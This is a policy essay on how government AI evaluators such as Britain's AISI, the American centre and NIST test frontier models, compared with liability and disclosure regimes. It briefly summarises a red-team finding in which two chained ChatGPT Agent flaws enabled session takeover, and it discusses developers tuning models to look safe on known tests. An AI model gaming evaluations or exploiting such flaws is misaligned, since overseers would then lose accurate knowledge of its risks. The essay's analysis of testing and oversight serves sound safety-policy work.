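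Secret knowledge also helps only if the people who hold it have access to the model. IFP reports that the agency responsible for protecting America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. AISI seems to have managed this better. Transformer notes that AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director.

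### Tests that developers haven't seen

Held-out tests address the fourth premise, because a developer can't tune its model to look safe on them. A developer can write secret questions of its own, but customers must take its word that it kept those questions from the people who train the model.

In July 2026 NIST launched a platform for such tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. As NIST (2026) describes it, outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs every model on the same data and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. If a developer hands over the model itself, the questions can stay at NIST. This could also ease the shortage of expert-written tasks, since a hospital or laboratory could contribute a hard test without publishing it or setting up its own evaluation. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, some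 using sensitive government data.

The NIST program is still far from testing frontier models for danger. It opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* say the tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and warn that good scores may not carry over to new data. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can stay away.

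Each score an evaluator reports reveals a little about the test, even if the questions stay secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally able versions of a model to a test of 200 questions, on which each version would average 50%. Luck alone moves a typical score by about 3.5 points, and the best of the 20 scores will on average be 6 or 7 points too high. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting submissions or publishing all of them. Questions sent to a closed model can also leak, so the evaluator has to keep replacing them, and each replacement takes an expert's time.

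### The same test for every developer

AISI's access to unreleased models from competing companies is probably the advantage that developers would find hardest to buy. A developer could spend ten times as much on testing and still not know whether its safeguards were weaker than those a competitor was about to release.

Suppose five developers each report that their safeguards stop 99% of attacks. Each chose its own attacks, so the figures can't be compared. AISI could run the same 1,000 attacks on all five models. If four models each fail about ten times and the fifth fails 60 times, AISI has found a problem without inventing a new attack. It can also take an attack that one developer reported and try it on the other four models. German bank supervisors missed a bias that this kind of comparison would have revealed.

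A common test can still be unfair. A scaffold that suits one company's model may hold back another's, so a ranking may reflect the evaluator's engineering rather than the models' abilities. Developers may also refuse access if they expect a published ranking to embarrass them. An evaluator could tell each developer privately where it stood and publish only the range, but customers and legislators would then learn less. Developers might withdraw their consent in any case. AISI's comparisons would have had large gaps if Anthropic and OpenAI had withheld their models for months instead of 17 days.

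### Pooling between institutes

Institutes that share their work can each do more with the same money, which weakens the third premise but doesn't affect the first. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. NIST also records later joint work by these two institutes and a list of key practices from the international network of institutes.

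Pooling helps most when the partners search differently. If three institutes each have an independent 40% chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6^3). If they all use the same methods, they tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the figure stays near 40%. Shared software such as Inspect saves labour but may make the institutes search more alike. Each extra partner also adds a place where secret questions can leak, and no institute can share all of its classified knowledge.

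Public evaluators could also pool public supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of the national programme to which AISI has priority access, has 5,448 specialised chips. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip per hour, 5% of its time is worth about $6 million a year, roughly IFP's whole computing allowance for an equipped American centre. Testers can use that time to try new methods on open-weight models before paying for tokens to test closed ones.

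Joint testing also depends on good relations between governments, which the White House's reported request to withhold new models from AISI put in doubt.

### Why Britain's findings appear and America's don't

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart do similar work, mostly on the same companies' models, so comparing them is close to a test of these ideas. In published accounts of three leading 2026 models, GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, their developers (OpenAI for the first, Anthropic for the other two) credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none.

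Differences in money and staff could explain much of this. Suppose the documents list eight findings and every tester at either institute was equally likely to have made each one. AISI, the British institute, has about three-quarters of the combined staff, so all eight would come from AISI about 10% of the time (0.75^8). If each institute's share of findings were proportional to its budget instead, the chance would be 29%, because AISI's budget is six times the other institute's. Neither probability is small enough to require another explanation.

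But the American centre has done better on a similar budget. In September 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's testers had combined the flaws into an attack that worked about half the time and would have let a hacker take over the session. If the budget barely changed, lack of money can't explain a fall from two findings to none.

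Neither body can compel anything, so legal authority doesn't explain the difference. AISI has more influence, which may encourage developers to cooperate, but that influence could equally result from its findings.

Continuity is a more plausible source of an edge. In 2026 the American centre lost two directors and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. In May the Commerce Department removed a page describing the centre's testing agreements with three developers. AISI also lost senior researchers and had an interim director, but nobody dismissed its leaders or told it to stop publishing.

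The American ban on publication probably explains less than it seems to. It applied to the centre's own reports, so developers could still have credited the centre in these documents, which are their own. The centre may have asked them not to. It may also have been busy with other work, since its mandate had shifted towards foreign models and national security. Measuring how well a model breaks into networks produces a capability score, which nobody would list as a vulnerability.

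All of this evidence comes from a few documents from two companies, which chose what to include. The documents don't show how serious the findings were or how many flaws both institutes missed. The British findings also didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Fable. The comparison suggests that a larger, steadier institute finds more, but not how much of the difference is due to size and how much to steadiness. More money might do little for Washington's institute if its directors kept leaving.

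### Those who would rather not rely on testers

Some sceptics think developers will pull further ahead no matter how much governments spend. Developers' staff use unreleased models every day, they keep much of what they learn secret because of competition, and the models now speed up their research, so outsiders may soon not know what to ask.

The spending gap alone is less alarming than it sounds. If a developer that outspends an evaluator fifty to one doubles its testing every year while the evaluator adds 20% a year, the ratio will pass 600 to one within five years. But if each doubling uncovers roughly one more flaw, as Böhme and Falk's work on software suggests, the developer's lead in flaws found will grow by only three or four. Checking a claim will take no more effort than before, and an evaluator's classified knowledge and access to competing developers' models don't depend on the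 ratio.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about whether evaluators would understand what they find. A right to information and staff inside the developer could alert an evaluator to a new kind of danger in models the developer uses only internally, but only if the evaluator's people could recognise it.

Other critics would rather make developers pay for harm and publish what they know than expand state testing. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when the firm knows more about the risk than the regulator does, as is true of AI. Under liability, the firm uses its greater resources to look for faults, and the state needs no experts until something goes wrong.

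Shavell also showed that liability can fail when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, which closely fits catastrophic risk. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million a year and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that a company pays for the risk before a catastrophe happens. A court would then have to estimate how much worse the accident might have been, and would need someone other than the developer to advise it.

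Disclosure laws, which California, New York and Illinois have passed for frontier developers, cost the state less. Any number of evaluators can use the published safety plans and incident reports, and a false statement gives prosecutors grounds for a case. But disclosure mainly helps evaluators check what developers say. A developer can't disclose a flaw it hasn't found, and a reader who never tests the model can't tell what a careful report leaves out.
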